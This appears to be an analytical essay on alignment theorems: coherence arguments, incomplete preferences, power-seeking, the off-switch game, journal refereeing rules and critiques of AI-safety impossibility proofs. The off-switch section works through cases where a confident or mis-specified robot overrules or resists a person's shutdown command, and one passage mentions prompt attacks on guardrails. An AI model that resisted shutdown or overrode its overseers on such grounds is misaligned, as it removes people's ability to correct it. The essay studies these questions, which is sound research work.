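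The countermodel has practical value too. Thornley's theorem that few useful agents lack a preference about whether their shutdown button is pressed also assumes Completeness, so an agent with preferential gaps might be useful and still lack that preference.

### What incomplete preferences cost

Critics have pointed out that the assumption about knowing future trades is strong. If the owner swaps the egg and dollar for the album, and the album is then lost, the rule can't prevent a bad result. Thornley would blame this on ignorance, not faulty preferences, which seems fair, since an expected utility maximiser can be unlucky in the same way. But real agents are nearly always ignorant of some of their future options, so a rule that does no harm to an agent with perfect foresight may leave a real one much worse off.

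*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) identifies a different problem with incomplete preferences. An agent whose preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance, though both sound reasonable. Independence, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a gamble that gives X to an otherwise identical gamble that gives Y. Negative Dominance requires that you prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer at least one of its possible results to at least one of the other's.

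The conflict appears in an agent that scores every outcome on two scales it can't weigh against each other, and prefers one option to another exactly when its average is higher on both. A coin toss between an outcome scoring 10 and 0 and one scoring 0 and 10 averages 5 on each scale, so the agent prefers the toss to a guaranteed outcome that scores 4 on each. Yet it doesn't prefer either possible result of the toss to the guaranteed outcome, because each is worse on one scale. Such agents are possible, but the example is a reason to doubt that incomplete preferences have no drawbacks.

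Some critics also argued that the rule makes the agent look complete from outside. Once the owner has swapped A+ for B and refused A, an observer would say that the owner ranks B at least as high as A+, and A+ above A, which is an ordinary ranking. That is true of any single run of trades. But an owner who starts another day with the album can swap it for A. The observer would then have to say that the owner ranks A at least as high as B, B at least as high as A+, and A+ above A, which is impossible. No utility function over the items fits both days. A function over whole histories would fit, but Shah showed that some such function fits any behavior.

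### Is the dispute only about a name?

Many readers objected to the title of Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, saying that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem exists and is about coherence. In the discussion, one critic preferred Eliezer Yudkowsky's looser description, roughly that if you aren't shooting yourself in the foot in some sense X, we can view you as having some coherence property Y. Plenty of coherence theorems fit that description, and Thornley's narrower definition guaranteed the conclusion that there are none.

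Thornley replied that the definition matched earlier writers' use of the phrase, and that the full claim was too long for a title. Thornley's more important reply was that once someone fills in X and Y, the resulting statement either isn't a theorem or doesn't support the conclusion about advanced AI. The critic answered that a name for a rough category of theorems shouldn't have to guarantee that the arguments people build on them are sound. Thornley agreed that people could use the name however they liked, as long as they didn't rely on a premise that is false on one interpretation and doesn't support their conclusion on the other.

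Another critic filled in X and Y and proved the result in a few lines. If an agent will pay to swap a first situation for a second, pay again to swap the second for a third, and then go back to the first without charging, anyone can lead it round the loop repeatedly and take its money each time. An agent that nobody can exploit in this way therefore has no such loops. The theorem is substantive, but it only rules out these loops. It assumes that the agent can put a price on every swap, so Completeness is already built into the set-up.

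The critics have a point about the title, which could lead readers to think Thornley denied that well-known mathematics exists. But Thornley's either/or claim holds up, and the small theorem about loops illustrates it. A more accurate title would be "No theorem derives expected utility maximisation from avoiding dominated strategies alone."

### A small theorem that states its setting

In their 2024 post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, John Wentworth and David Lorell specify their setting exactly before proving a theorem in it. An agent moves through states at fixed times, and its current state and action fully determine the next state. Its choice of action can depend only on the time and its current state. Only the final state has value.

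In this setting, some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value. One example is the policy of an agent that can reach any state from any other but always stays where it is. Staying is optimal from state 1 only if state 1 is worth at least as much as state 2, and from state 2 only if state 2 is worth at least as much as state 1. The two states must therefore have equal value, and so must every other pair.

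The general proof works backwards from the final states. A state's value at a given time is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. If a policy chooses A over B on one occasion and B over A on another at the same time step, it can be optimal only if A and B have equal value at that step, and so do the final states it reaches from them. If these equalities link all the final states, they must all have the same value. If they don't, Wentworth and Lorell show how to construct unequal values for which the policy is optimal.

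Models where the claim fails also show which hypothesis the result depends on. If the agent can earn rewards along the way, then any policy is optimal for some rewards, because we can reward the agent enough at each step for whatever it does. This is Shah's recipe again, and here it shows that the result needs a hypothesis ruling out such rewards. Wentworth and Lorell think coherence is informative only about systems whose behaviour aims mostly at distant results. They compare this with electric fields. Charges placed in the right spots can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible where there are no charges.

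The theorem extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. It involves no trades or adversaries, so the common objection that nobody will try to money-pump an AI doesn't apply. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about which state it is in, and they expect a realistic version to be considerably harder.

Because the setting is exact, it is easy to apply to other cases. In the corridor, the agent makes at most two choices, one between shutting down and going through the doorway and the other between A and B. It never faces the same pair of options twice, so it can't contradict itself. Since every policy is also optimal for some unequal values, an agent that shuts down is as coherent as one that goes through the doorway.

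The toy theorem doesn't apply to Thornley's egg owner either, so it doesn't refute that countermodel. The rule requires the owner to remember having turned down A+, but agents in this setting have no memory beyond the state. We could write the memory into the state, but "the album, after giving up A+" and "the album all along" would then be different final states, which may have different values.

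A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* accepted the result but asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to come from the restricted set it describes. The commenter thought people move between a harmless claim, that some utility function describes an agent's behaviour, and a frightening one, that the agent works like a utility maximiser inside or cares about the resources we care about. The challenge is fair, and Wentworth and Lorell don't answer it in the post. But they do say that the theorem applies when optimisation for distant results dominates, so a sceptic can see what someone would have to establish about a real system before applying the theorem to it.

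### The off switch

People have tested the power-seeking theorems with countermodels because the theorems suggest danger. Reassuring theorems need the same testing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game in 2016 to show that a robot might have a good reason to let people switch it off. In the game, the robot cares only about a person's interests but doesn't know the value to that person of an action it is considering. It can take the action, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who knows the value and can either allow the action or switch the robot off.

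If the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and switching off is worth 0. A robot that is 60% confident the action is good expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from acting at once. If it defers, the person allows the action only when it is good, so the robot expects 0.6 × 10 = 6.

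Some people take this to show that a robot uncertain about human values will accept being switched off. The table shows whether it still does when the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, allowing bad actions and blocking good ones.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to someone who never errs | Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
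| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 95% confident in its choice should overrule a person who errs one time in ten, even though it is still uncertain and cares only about that person's interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this, and their paper analyses people who make mistakes. The robot's reason to defer depends on how its uncertainty compares with the person's error rate.

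Ryan Carey published a more troubling set of cases in 2018, in which the programmers are at fault. A robot that learns human values follows a shutdown command because the command is evidence about which actions are good. In Carey's cases, an error in the robot's reward function means the command no longer provides that evidence. For example, suppose the programmers give the robot a list of possible human goals, and by mistake the action it is considering is good under every one of them, when its true value is −10. The robot is uncertain which goal is right, but it judges the action good whichever one is, so it interprets a person's attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

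The robot calculates that deferring to a perfect judge is exactly as good as acting at once, so the guarantee that deferring is never worse still holds. But the robot no longer has a reason to defer, and any delay or chance of human error would make acting at once look better. The reassuring reading depended on the truth being somewhere on the programmers' list. Carey concluded that researchers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of the system works correctly, instead of relying on the whole reward function.

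*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds a difficulty even when the person makes no errors. People with competing values sometimes can't compare two options, but the usual ways of collecting preference data force them to pick one, so a fully rational person can look to the AI like someone with limited judgement. As the table shows, a robot has less reason to defer to someone it thinks makes errors. The paper argues that, to recover its result when values compete, we must stop assuming that preferences are complete, a condition that Thornley's egg owner also violates.

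### What a countermodel leaves open

A countermodel can refute "this must happen" or "this follows from the theorem", but it can't show that the claimed outcome is unlikely. The trained agent that shuts down nine times out of ten proves that the theorem doesn't predict what trained agents do. It doesn't show that real training has this effect, because the 90% was an assumption. Concluding from this example that power-seeking is improbable would repeat the mistake of reading "four assignments out of six" as "probably".

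The twitching robot doesn't show that goal-directed AI is unlikely either, since hardly anyone has a reason to build a robot that only twitches. The agent that keeps its wedding album shows that an advanced AI could have incomplete preferences, but not that training tends to produce them. Grace's observation that humans are still inconsistent is a different kind of evidence, because it describes how real creatures have turned out.

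The countermodels in this section also differ greatly in how realistic they are. A designer would have to make a special effort to give a robot a utility function over its own twitches, while a supervisor who wrongly blocks one good action in ten is quite ordinary. Both are equally good refutations, but only the supervisor is a practical concern for engineers, and how much of a concern depends on how often real supervisors make such mistakes.

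## What do referees and journals ask for?

Authors can voluntarily list their hypotheses, say that their result does not establish the nearest stronger claim, write out the target claim and look for countermodels. Journals and conferences can require some of these practices for publication. Whether they do depends on their written rules and on how they treat papers that ignore them.

### The Alignment Journal

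The Alignment Journal, announced in 2026, is a peer-reviewed journal for the scientific foundations of alignment. Several people from the earlier examples help run it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the off-switch game with colleagues, and Vanessa Kosoy, who questioned Turner's reading of his first theorem, are senior editors. Conitzer and Krakovna sit on the advisory board.

The journal judges papers on correctness, on insight and on whether at least some alignment researchers would find them the most valuable thing to read now. Besides valid proofs, correctness requires claims "worthy of belief" and caveats presented "with prominence appropriate to their seriousness", for example in the abstract. Under this rule, a referee could have asked Kalai and colleagues to include in their abstract the paper's denial that hallucination is inevitable.

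Referees still have to decide how serious a caveat is. In a theorem about power-seeking, one referee might see the assumption that all goals are equally likely as a standard idealisation, while another might think the whole argument depends on it. The journal gives no test for deciding this, so its senior editors will have to develop a standard case by case.

The journal also asks for more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees, refutations of published papers and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain. Failed formalisations are rarely published. But someone who tries to turn an informal claim into a theorem, and finds that it needs an implausible premise, has discovered a linking assumption that other people were relying on without noticing.

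In September the organisers were inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that submissions were open. At that point the journal's home page listed no published papers and four manuscripts under review, two of which had no reviewers yet. So there is no record of how the editors apply the rule about caveats.

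One of the four manuscripts, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends an earlier theorem. That theorem showed that, within a particular framework, any almost optimal and general agent must know enough about its environment for someone to roughly reconstruct the environment by querying the agent. The new theorem no longer assumes that the agent is deterministic or that it can observe everything, as the abstract makes clear. But the title leaves out "almost optimal" and "within a particular framework", and many people would take "general agents" to include the chatbot on their phone. A referee has to decide whether the omission is serious enough to fix.

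### What went wrong the first time

The journal grew out of ILIAD, a series of alignment conferences with a mathematical focus. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes the organisers' first attempt at refereeing, after a conference of about 120 people in 2024. They took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers, which they call "silly". They had little experience of running reviews, found the work a burden and struggled to apply a consistent standard. They were happy with the number and overall quality of submissions.

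They had also randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two others to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This matters a great deal for theorems about AI, because an outsider may judge well whether a conclusion sounds too strong but is unlikely to notice that the result depends mostly on a condition hidden in a definition.

Larger venues have a similar problem. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced in October that it was giving up its single yearly deadline, partly because assigning all reviewers at once meant choosing them by availability, not necessarily expertise. The Alignment Journal lists manuscripts publicly and lets researchers nominate themselves to review them. Volunteers may already accept a paper's framework and so be less likely to question its assumptions. The journal's organisers recognise that volunteers could be biased, but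 think they are probably less biased than reviewers suggested by authors.

### A second abstract, by a reviewer

In the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organisers published each accepted paper with two abstracts, one by the author and one by a reviewer. They argued that a reviewer spends hours understanding a paper, but when reviews are confidential, readers normally learn only that the paper was accepted. The journal will also publish two abstracts, and now calls the reviewer's a "review summary".

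The Alignment Journal's organisers have published the instructions they gave reviewers at ODYSSEY. They ask the reviewer to write the abstract that a potential reader would most want to see first, in about 150 to 500 words. It should include caveats, strengths, weaknesses, implications and the relation to earlier work "as appropriate". It should avoid an overall verdict and describe any deficiencies so that readers can judge for themselves. The reviewer can reuse text from anyone in the review discussion, including the authors, and can sign the abstract or remain anonymous.

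These instructions leave the choice of caveats to the reviewer. Under the journal's firmer policy on missing materials, the reviewer's abstract should alert readers when authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work. There is no similar rule that the abstract should name a theorem's strongest assumption.

At ODYSSEY the organisers offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for writing the abstract. Papers averaged two and a half reviews, so this came to about $850 a paper. For the journal they have suggested a base of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week the review is early and $300 for the abstract. A reviewer who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early, and then the abstract, would earn $1,500. Only the bonus for excellence could reward a reviewer for questioning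 a paper's assumptions, and it depends on what the editor considers excellent.

Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer's abstract. They can ask for changes, and if the reviewer and editors refuse, they can withdraw the paper. The organisers expected arguments over this at ODYSSEY but report very few. The right to withdraw seems fair to authors, but it protects readers less. The journal requires every submission to be on a public preprint server already, so a paper withdrawn over a caveat stays online without it. Editors also promise to look for wording that both sides can accept, which could make a warning vaguer.

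Some people asked the organisers whether editors, rather than reviewers, should write these abstracts. An editor could summarise the whole discussion more neutrally, whereas a reviewer may just repeat their first report, partly because revising it means admitting they changed their mind. The organisers replied that they don't pay editors, that editors usually know the paper less well, and that by the end of the process it is clear which reviewer would do the job best. They would reconsider if problems appeared. For theorems, the reviewer seems the better choice, since someone who has worked through the proof is more likely to know which hypothesis is essential.

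### Demski's paper on updateless decision theory

The organisers published three pairs of abstracts from ODYSSEY. They picked them to show the value of the format, so other pairs may be less impressive.

One pair is for a paper by the alignment researcher Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, or UDT. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a coin. On tails they ask you for $100, and on heads they give you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, planning to pay is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An agent that reconsiders after seeing tails would keep its money, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to change. Researchers call a decision theory reflectively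 consistent if an agent that uses it would choose to keep it.

Demski's abstract, about a hundred words long, says that the first published proofs of UDT's reflective consistency were not entirely satisfying because they relied on strong assumptions, and presents the paper as a new attempt. It describes communication between the same agent at different moments as a "release valve" for pressures that could otherwise lead the agent to rewrite itself. It does not mention any assumptions of the new theorems, so a reader could easily conclude that the new proofs do not rely on strong assumptions.

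The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, used nearly five hundred words and warned that the new theorems also "rely on strong assumptions that require careful scrutiny". Both abstracts can be accurate, since the new assumptions might be weaker than the old ones but still strong. Herrmann also includes the first theorem's condition. In certain decision problems that meet Demski's definition of fairness, UDT never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as it trusts that it will follow its own advice. The second theorem gives conditions under which that trust is self-justifying.

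Herrmann then names an assumption that readers might miss, that different instances of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. The framework also treats two copies that see different things the same way as one agent that could have seen either. Herrmann says this suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits what the framework can contribute to the dispute between them. This limit is useful to state because people who read that UDT trusts itself may well conclude that the result shows it is better than the alternatives.

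Demski's paper already acknowledged much of this, and Herrmann praises its openness. Herrmann's reviewer abstract mainly moved the caveats from the body to the top, as the journal's correctness criterion would require. But a preprint server shows only the author's abstract, so people who find the paper there won't see Herrmann's. Reviewers therefore need to ask for the most serious caveat to appear in the author's own abstract.

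Another pair concerns a mathematical model of how AI systems improve with size. The authors report that general capabilities "emerge abruptly at a threshold model scale". The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explains that the model assumes the best possible split of a fixed capacity between specialised and general-purpose circuits. It leaves out learning, training dynamics and the availability of data. The sudden jump therefore appears when one compares systems of different capacity, and does not describe the training of a single system. The authors had mentioned a predictor that "optimally" uses its capacity, but few readers would infer all of these limits from that word.

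In the third abstract, an anonymous reviewer explains a result about very wide neural networks and calls it a fairly straightforward extension of known work, but does not warn about applying the result to networks that people train in practice.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Most papers about AI go to large conferences. One of the biggest, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), introduced a checklist for authors in 2021, the year it published Turner and colleagues' paper on power-seeking. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" to each item and can add a short justification. Three items in the 2026 wording matter for theorems.

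| Item | What authors must answer | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Do the main claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions and scope? | Give important assumptions and limitations there too. Ambitious goals can serve as motivation if the paper makes clear that it does not reach them |
| Limitations | Does the paper discuss its limitations? | Point out strong assumptions, how robust the results are if they fail, and how they might fail in practice |
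| Theory | Does the paper state all assumptions and prove every theoretical result? | State or reference the assumptions in the theorem itself |

The guidance on ambitious goals comes close to requiring papers to state what their results do not show. A paper that opens with the danger of AI taking power and then proves something about finite maps has to make clear that it hasn't proved that the danger is real. The guidance on limitations is also good, since asking how an assumption might fail in practice is asking about linking assumptions.

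NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist, but a "no" with a proper justification is acceptable and generally not grounds for rejection. The guidance sets no penalty for an unjustified "yes", so reviewers have to catch one, and they use the answers as one factor among several. NeurIPS also tells them not to punish authors for being honest about limitations, which removes one reason to hide them. The answers appear with the published paper, so readers can check them too. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a trial that year in which NeurIPS used a language model to check papers against the list for their authors.

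The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors presents the checklist as a way to help authors reflect on responsible research. Reflection is probably a realistic aim, because an author who sincerely believes that their theorem supports their claim will tick "yes" even if it doesn't.

The NeurIPS (2026) reviewer guidelines for theory papers make correctness the primary criterion, though reviewers don't have to verify every line. Reviewers should also consider whether the assumptions are appropriate, weighing them against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". Comparing assumptions with those norms is a weak test in a young field. If every earlier paper on power-seeking assumes random goals, the next one meets the norm by doing the same. The guidelines also ask for "clear scoping", which means identifying what kind of theoretical contribution the paper makes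 and what is new in it, not limiting what the theorem implies about real systems.

NeurIPS lets authors submit a paper as a negative result if the result is surprising, matters to an important question and contradicts a widely held belief. Shah's twitching robot might have qualified in 2018, since many people in alignment thought that coherence implied goals. The slippery corridor would not have, although anyone applying the original theorem to a real robot would want to know about it. The Alignment Journal invites a wider range of negative results, but the papers must still offer insight and be valuable to read now.

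AI tools may change how referees divide their time. The Alignment Journal plans to give reviewers an AI-written report after they submit their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impression. The journal cites a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference, which gave an AI review to each of 22,977 submissions. In a survey afterwards, respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, and finding technical errors was among the measures with the largest advantage. The AI reviews were weaker at judging novelty and significance, and 49% of reviewers said the AI reviews missed things that a person would catch. Models have improved since then. If they can reliably check proofs, human referees will have more time to check whether the theorem supports the claim in the introduction, which a proof checker can't do.

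### Refereeing after publication

Most of the objections to the power-seeking and coherence theorems came from comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post work without prior review. The commenters have probably spent longer on these theorems than any journal's referees have.

But commenters choose what to read, and the journal's organisers say that posts outside the most popular often get no deep expert review. An author can also ignore a comment, and a citation of the post's title leaves out any objection made below it. When forum members discussed a more formal review process, one doubted that reviewers would reason better than the authors, and expected them to repeat their existing disagreements.

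LessWrong also holds an annual review each winter, in which members nominate posts from the previous calendar year, write reviews of them and vote. Posts from 2024, such as Wentworth and Lorell's on coherence, were reviewed in the winter of 2025–26. The delay gives people time to find countermodels and authors time to change their minds, though one year isn't always enough. Turner added the disclaimer to his 2021 post a few months after the review of that year's posts. The review has no fixed list of things an author must state, and a low vote has no consequence beyond the author's reputation.

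Forum posts have the advantage that authors can add a warning at the top years later, as Turner did. The Alignment Journal treats the published article as permanent and unchanging, so an author who discovers a serious caveat after publication can add it to the preprint but not to the official version. The journal's organisers had earlier considered letting authors keep updating their papers, with the reviewed version preserved alongside and fresh reviews if someone found a problem later. They also decided against hosting public comments on the ODYSSEY proceedings because they couldn't moderate them. A reader suggested linking to discussions elsewhere, and the organisers were open to this if each author could choose.

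### The missing requirement

The table compares these rules with the five practices.

| Practice | Alignment Journal criteria | Reviewer's abstract | NeurIPS checklist and guidelines | Forum review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the hypotheses | Only where they amount to caveats | If the reviewer thinks it appropriate | Asked of every theorem | If a commenter asks |
| State non-implications | Required for serious caveats, prominently | If the reviewer thinks it appropriate | Asked for when a paper mentions goals it doesn't reach | If a commenter asks |
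| Write the target claim precisely | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Exhibit countermodels | Welcome as submissions | Not required | Possible as negative results, with a high bar | Common, but voluntary |
| Have a referee check the fit | Implied by "worthy of belief" | The reviewer can report it | Reviewers judge whether claims are well supported | Anyone can do it |

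None of these venues requires an author to look for a countermodel or to write the target claim precisely. Without a precise target claim, the other rules are harder to apply. Suppose someone submits a paper on the corridor example to NeurIPS. The theorem states that the agent perfectly maximises average reward, a limitations paragraph covers slippery floors, and the introduction mentions that nobody has yet shown power-seeking in real systems. The abstract ends by suggesting that advanced AI "may tend to seek power".

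The author can honestly answer "yes" to all three items. A referee who suspects that the last sentence goes too far can't check it against the theorem, because the sentence doesn't specify which systems, how much power or how likely. If the referee asks for a caveat, the author can add that real systems may differ, which is true of every theorem about AI and rules out nothing.

The Alignment Journal declines interpretability papers, which study what goes on inside trained models, without review if they report what they found in a model "without a formal claim about what such findings can establish". This is the right kind of rule, but the journal has no equivalent for papers that prove theorems, which can leave readers to guess what the result is supposed to establish about real AI.

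## Which of these practices have alignment authors adopted?

In ten formal papers on alignment, eight of them from 2025 or 2026, authors usually state their theorem's hypotheses, and nearly all deny some stronger conclusion somewhere in the text. Few write down precisely what they think the theorem implies about real AI. The papers are not a random sample. Two were included because their conclusions are so sweeping, and two pairs share authors, so the counts don't show how common any practice is in the field.

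Four of the ten papers argue that making AI safe has limits. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that aligning AI through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction, and offers five groups of theorems as confirmation. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a system with general intelligence. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit on a gatekeeper that checks programs before they run.

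Three other papers offer something to build on. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that capable agents of a certain kind encode a model of their environment. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) designs a debate between two AI systems that rewards honesty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true for that debate to make an AI system safe. The remaining three papers are the power-seeking papers of 2021 and 2022 and the 2025 preprint on hallucination.

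| Paper | Hypotheses in the main theorem? | Says what does not follow? | Target claim precise? | Gives a case where the claim fails? | Refereed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Yes | In the closing discussion | No | Yes, about the route an agent takes | Yes |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Yes | Near the end | No | Lists three exceptions | Yes |
| Kalai and colleagues | Yes | In the third section | Partly | Yes, a system that can abstain | Later version |
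| Richens and colleagues | Yes | In the discussion | Partly | Yes, as a second theorem | Yes |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Yes | In the introduction | Partly | Yes, for older protocols | None named |
| Buhl and colleagues | No theorem of its own | In the abstract and introduction | Yes | Lists many | No |
| Yao | No | Yes, but contradicts it elsewhere | No | No | None named |
| Vassilev | No | Yes, about a distant claim | Yes, but it doesn't match the theorem | No | None named |
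| Gumbau Mezquita | No | In the introduction | No | Yes, for narrow systems | None named |
| Pérez-Acle | Yes | In the abstract and a headed list | Yes | Yes, programs with a time limit | None named |

"None named" means that the paper gives no refereed venue. The evidence is firmer for the safety-case sketch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists it among the research on alignment safety cases and reports that none of that work had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast.

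Every paper denies some stronger claim, but only two do so in the abstract. Six of the nine papers with theorems state the hypotheses in place, and those six include all four that referees have accepted in some form. Referees may have prompted this, or careful authors may get through refereeing more easily, and ten hand-picked papers can't show which.

Stating the informal target claim precisely is the rarest practice. Tarsney's work on power, which is outside the sample, shows that an author can define such a claim before proving anything about it.

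### A theorem about program length

Vassilev asks whether guardrails can be robust. Vassilev calls an AI system aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks the others, and models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when given a proof it can verify. The main theorem is that for any checker there is a truth it cannot verify. Vassilev concludes from this that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

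Before the theorem, Vassilev gives an example of the kind of truth in question, that "x is an adversarial prompt" the policy forbids. The conclusion would have some support if the theorem were about such truths. But the proof in the appendix uses a different statement, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", which is about how short a program could be and still print the prompt. For example, a short program can print "hello" a million times, but printing a million random letters takes a long one.

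The argument comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Suppose the checker could verify, for some prompt, that no program shorter than a million bits prints it. Then a program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing this for some prompt, and print that prompt. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits and the rest of the search program has a fixed length, so the program would be shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the proof it found. The checker therefore can't verify any such statement.

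Chaitin's argument establishes a real limit on proof, but whether a filter blocks a prompt does not depend on the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt. Suppose a chatbot answers only a hundred approved questions, matched word for word, and blocks everything else. Chaitin's argument applies to its checker as it does to any other, yet no harmful prompt gets through. The chatbot is not much use, but it is a counterexample because the conclusion was about any policy.

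A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Its proof has two cases, and in one of them the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied there because the checker doesn't verify the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker fails to verify, and a checker should not verify a false one.

Vassilev then extends the results to artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, arguing that every AI system relies on computation. The extension is easy because the proof uses no facts about AI. Vassilev explicitly rejects only one inference from the results, that future systems cannot prove scientific truths unknown today, and few readers of a paper on guardrails would have drawn it.

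The claim about guardrails may be largely true in practice. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. That is good evidence about the agents in the competition, and the theorem adds nothing to it. The practical advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the policy doesn't depend on the theorem either.

### The summary and the proofs of *The Alignment Trap*

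Yao provides a plain-language summary as well as an abstract, so it is easy to compare the claims with the proofs. One claim is that verifying an AI system's safety is "coNP-complete", even if people tolerate some errors. For problems in this class, no known method is quick in every case, and Yao warns in the summary that a check could take longer than the age of the universe.

The proof turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no inputs into a policy that is unsafe exactly when the formula is false. Checking that the policy is perfectly safe then means checking that the formula is always true, which is a standard hard problem. A formula that is not always true may be false for only one of the 2^m possible inputs, so the proof works only if the tolerated error rate is below 1 in 2^m. This condition is missing from the abstract and the summary.

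Yao argues that society will demand an error rate of one in a billion from powerful systems. The proof applies only to error rates below 1 in 2^m, where m is the number of yes-or-no inputs to the policy, so it covers this rate only when m is 29 or less. A policy with 29 such inputs has about 537 million possible input combinations, which a computer can check in nine minutes at one microsecond each. For larger systems, the proof does not apply to this rate, yet Yao concludes that the rate "falls squarely within this intractable region for any sufficiently complex system".

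Another proof might still establish hardness at that tolerance. About three billion random tests without a failure can give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, but they offer little protection against someone who searches for the bad inputs. Yao reasonably makes this point in defending worst-case analysis.

Another claim is that safe policies have "measure zero" among all the policies a network could have, as a line has zero area in a plane, so a policy picked at random would have zero probability of being safe. The proof defines a safety margin for each setting of the network's weights, and this margin changes continuously with the weights. The next step is that an arbitrarily small change can always push the margin below the required level. But continuity implies that if a network's margin is above the required level, all sufficiently small changes leave it above.

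A network with a single weight illustrates the problem. It multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by its weight, and any output above 1 is unsafe. With a weight of 0.8, the output would be unsafe only for inputs above 1.25, which is 0.25 beyond the largest input the network receives. If the required margin is 0.25, the safe weights include the whole interval from 0 to 0.8.

The paper's own experiment is evidence against the claim. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability under 1%. If safe policies had measure zero, we would expect the sample to contain none. Yao presents the result as support because safe policies were rare, but one in 269 is a far higher rate than the paper implies when it estimates that a search would need about 2^1,000,000 samples.

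The claim concerns perfect safety, while the experiment tolerated a 1% hazard, but Yao also has a theorem that extends the measure-zero result to every positive tolerance. Its proof assumes that the policies within a larger tolerance are a subset of those within a smaller one, when the reverse is true. The theorem fails at a tolerance of 100%, where every policy counts as safe, because the set of all policies can't have measure zero.

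Yao lists the hypotheses behind a theorem that training will never reach a safe policy, giving four "core assumptions" in a box and three numbered axioms, each with a justification. The first axiom states that the safe set is extremely thin, so the theorem assumes most of what it is supposed to establish. Measure zero is not thin enough, although the version in the main text suggests it is. Training could still reach a set of measure zero, just as somebody crossing a room would walk into an infinitely thin wall. The axiom requires a set more like a thread.

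Yao's statement of what does not follow from the results has a similar problem. In the discussion section, Yao calls the results "not a declaration of impossibility", but the first section concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible", and Yao writes in the closing pages that there is no way around it. Yao reports that a formal verification in Lean is in progress, but Lean's kernel would reject the step about the margin.

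### A similar limit with the conditions attached

Pérez-Acle also proves an impossibility result about AI safety. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what to allow and one for what to refuse, and every entry needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Programs must never perform a forbidden operation (such as "open the safe"), must not let their published output depend on a secret, and must eventually answer every request.

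The proof builds a program that first simulates some other computation and opens the safe only if that computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. No procedure can confirm this for every computation that never finishes, so no sound rulebook can list all the safe programs. In one example, the program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It passes every test of up to a million steps, but it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026.

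The theorem begins "Assume universal programs", which an earlier section of the paper defines. The theorem treats the three rules separately. Watching a program will eventually reveal any forbidden operation it performs, so a rulebook can list all the violations of the first rule. For secrecy and for answering requests, a rulebook can list neither the violations nor the compliant programs. The secrecy result doesn't account for how long the program takes to publish, and Pérez-Acle notes that it doesn't extend to every definition of secrecy.

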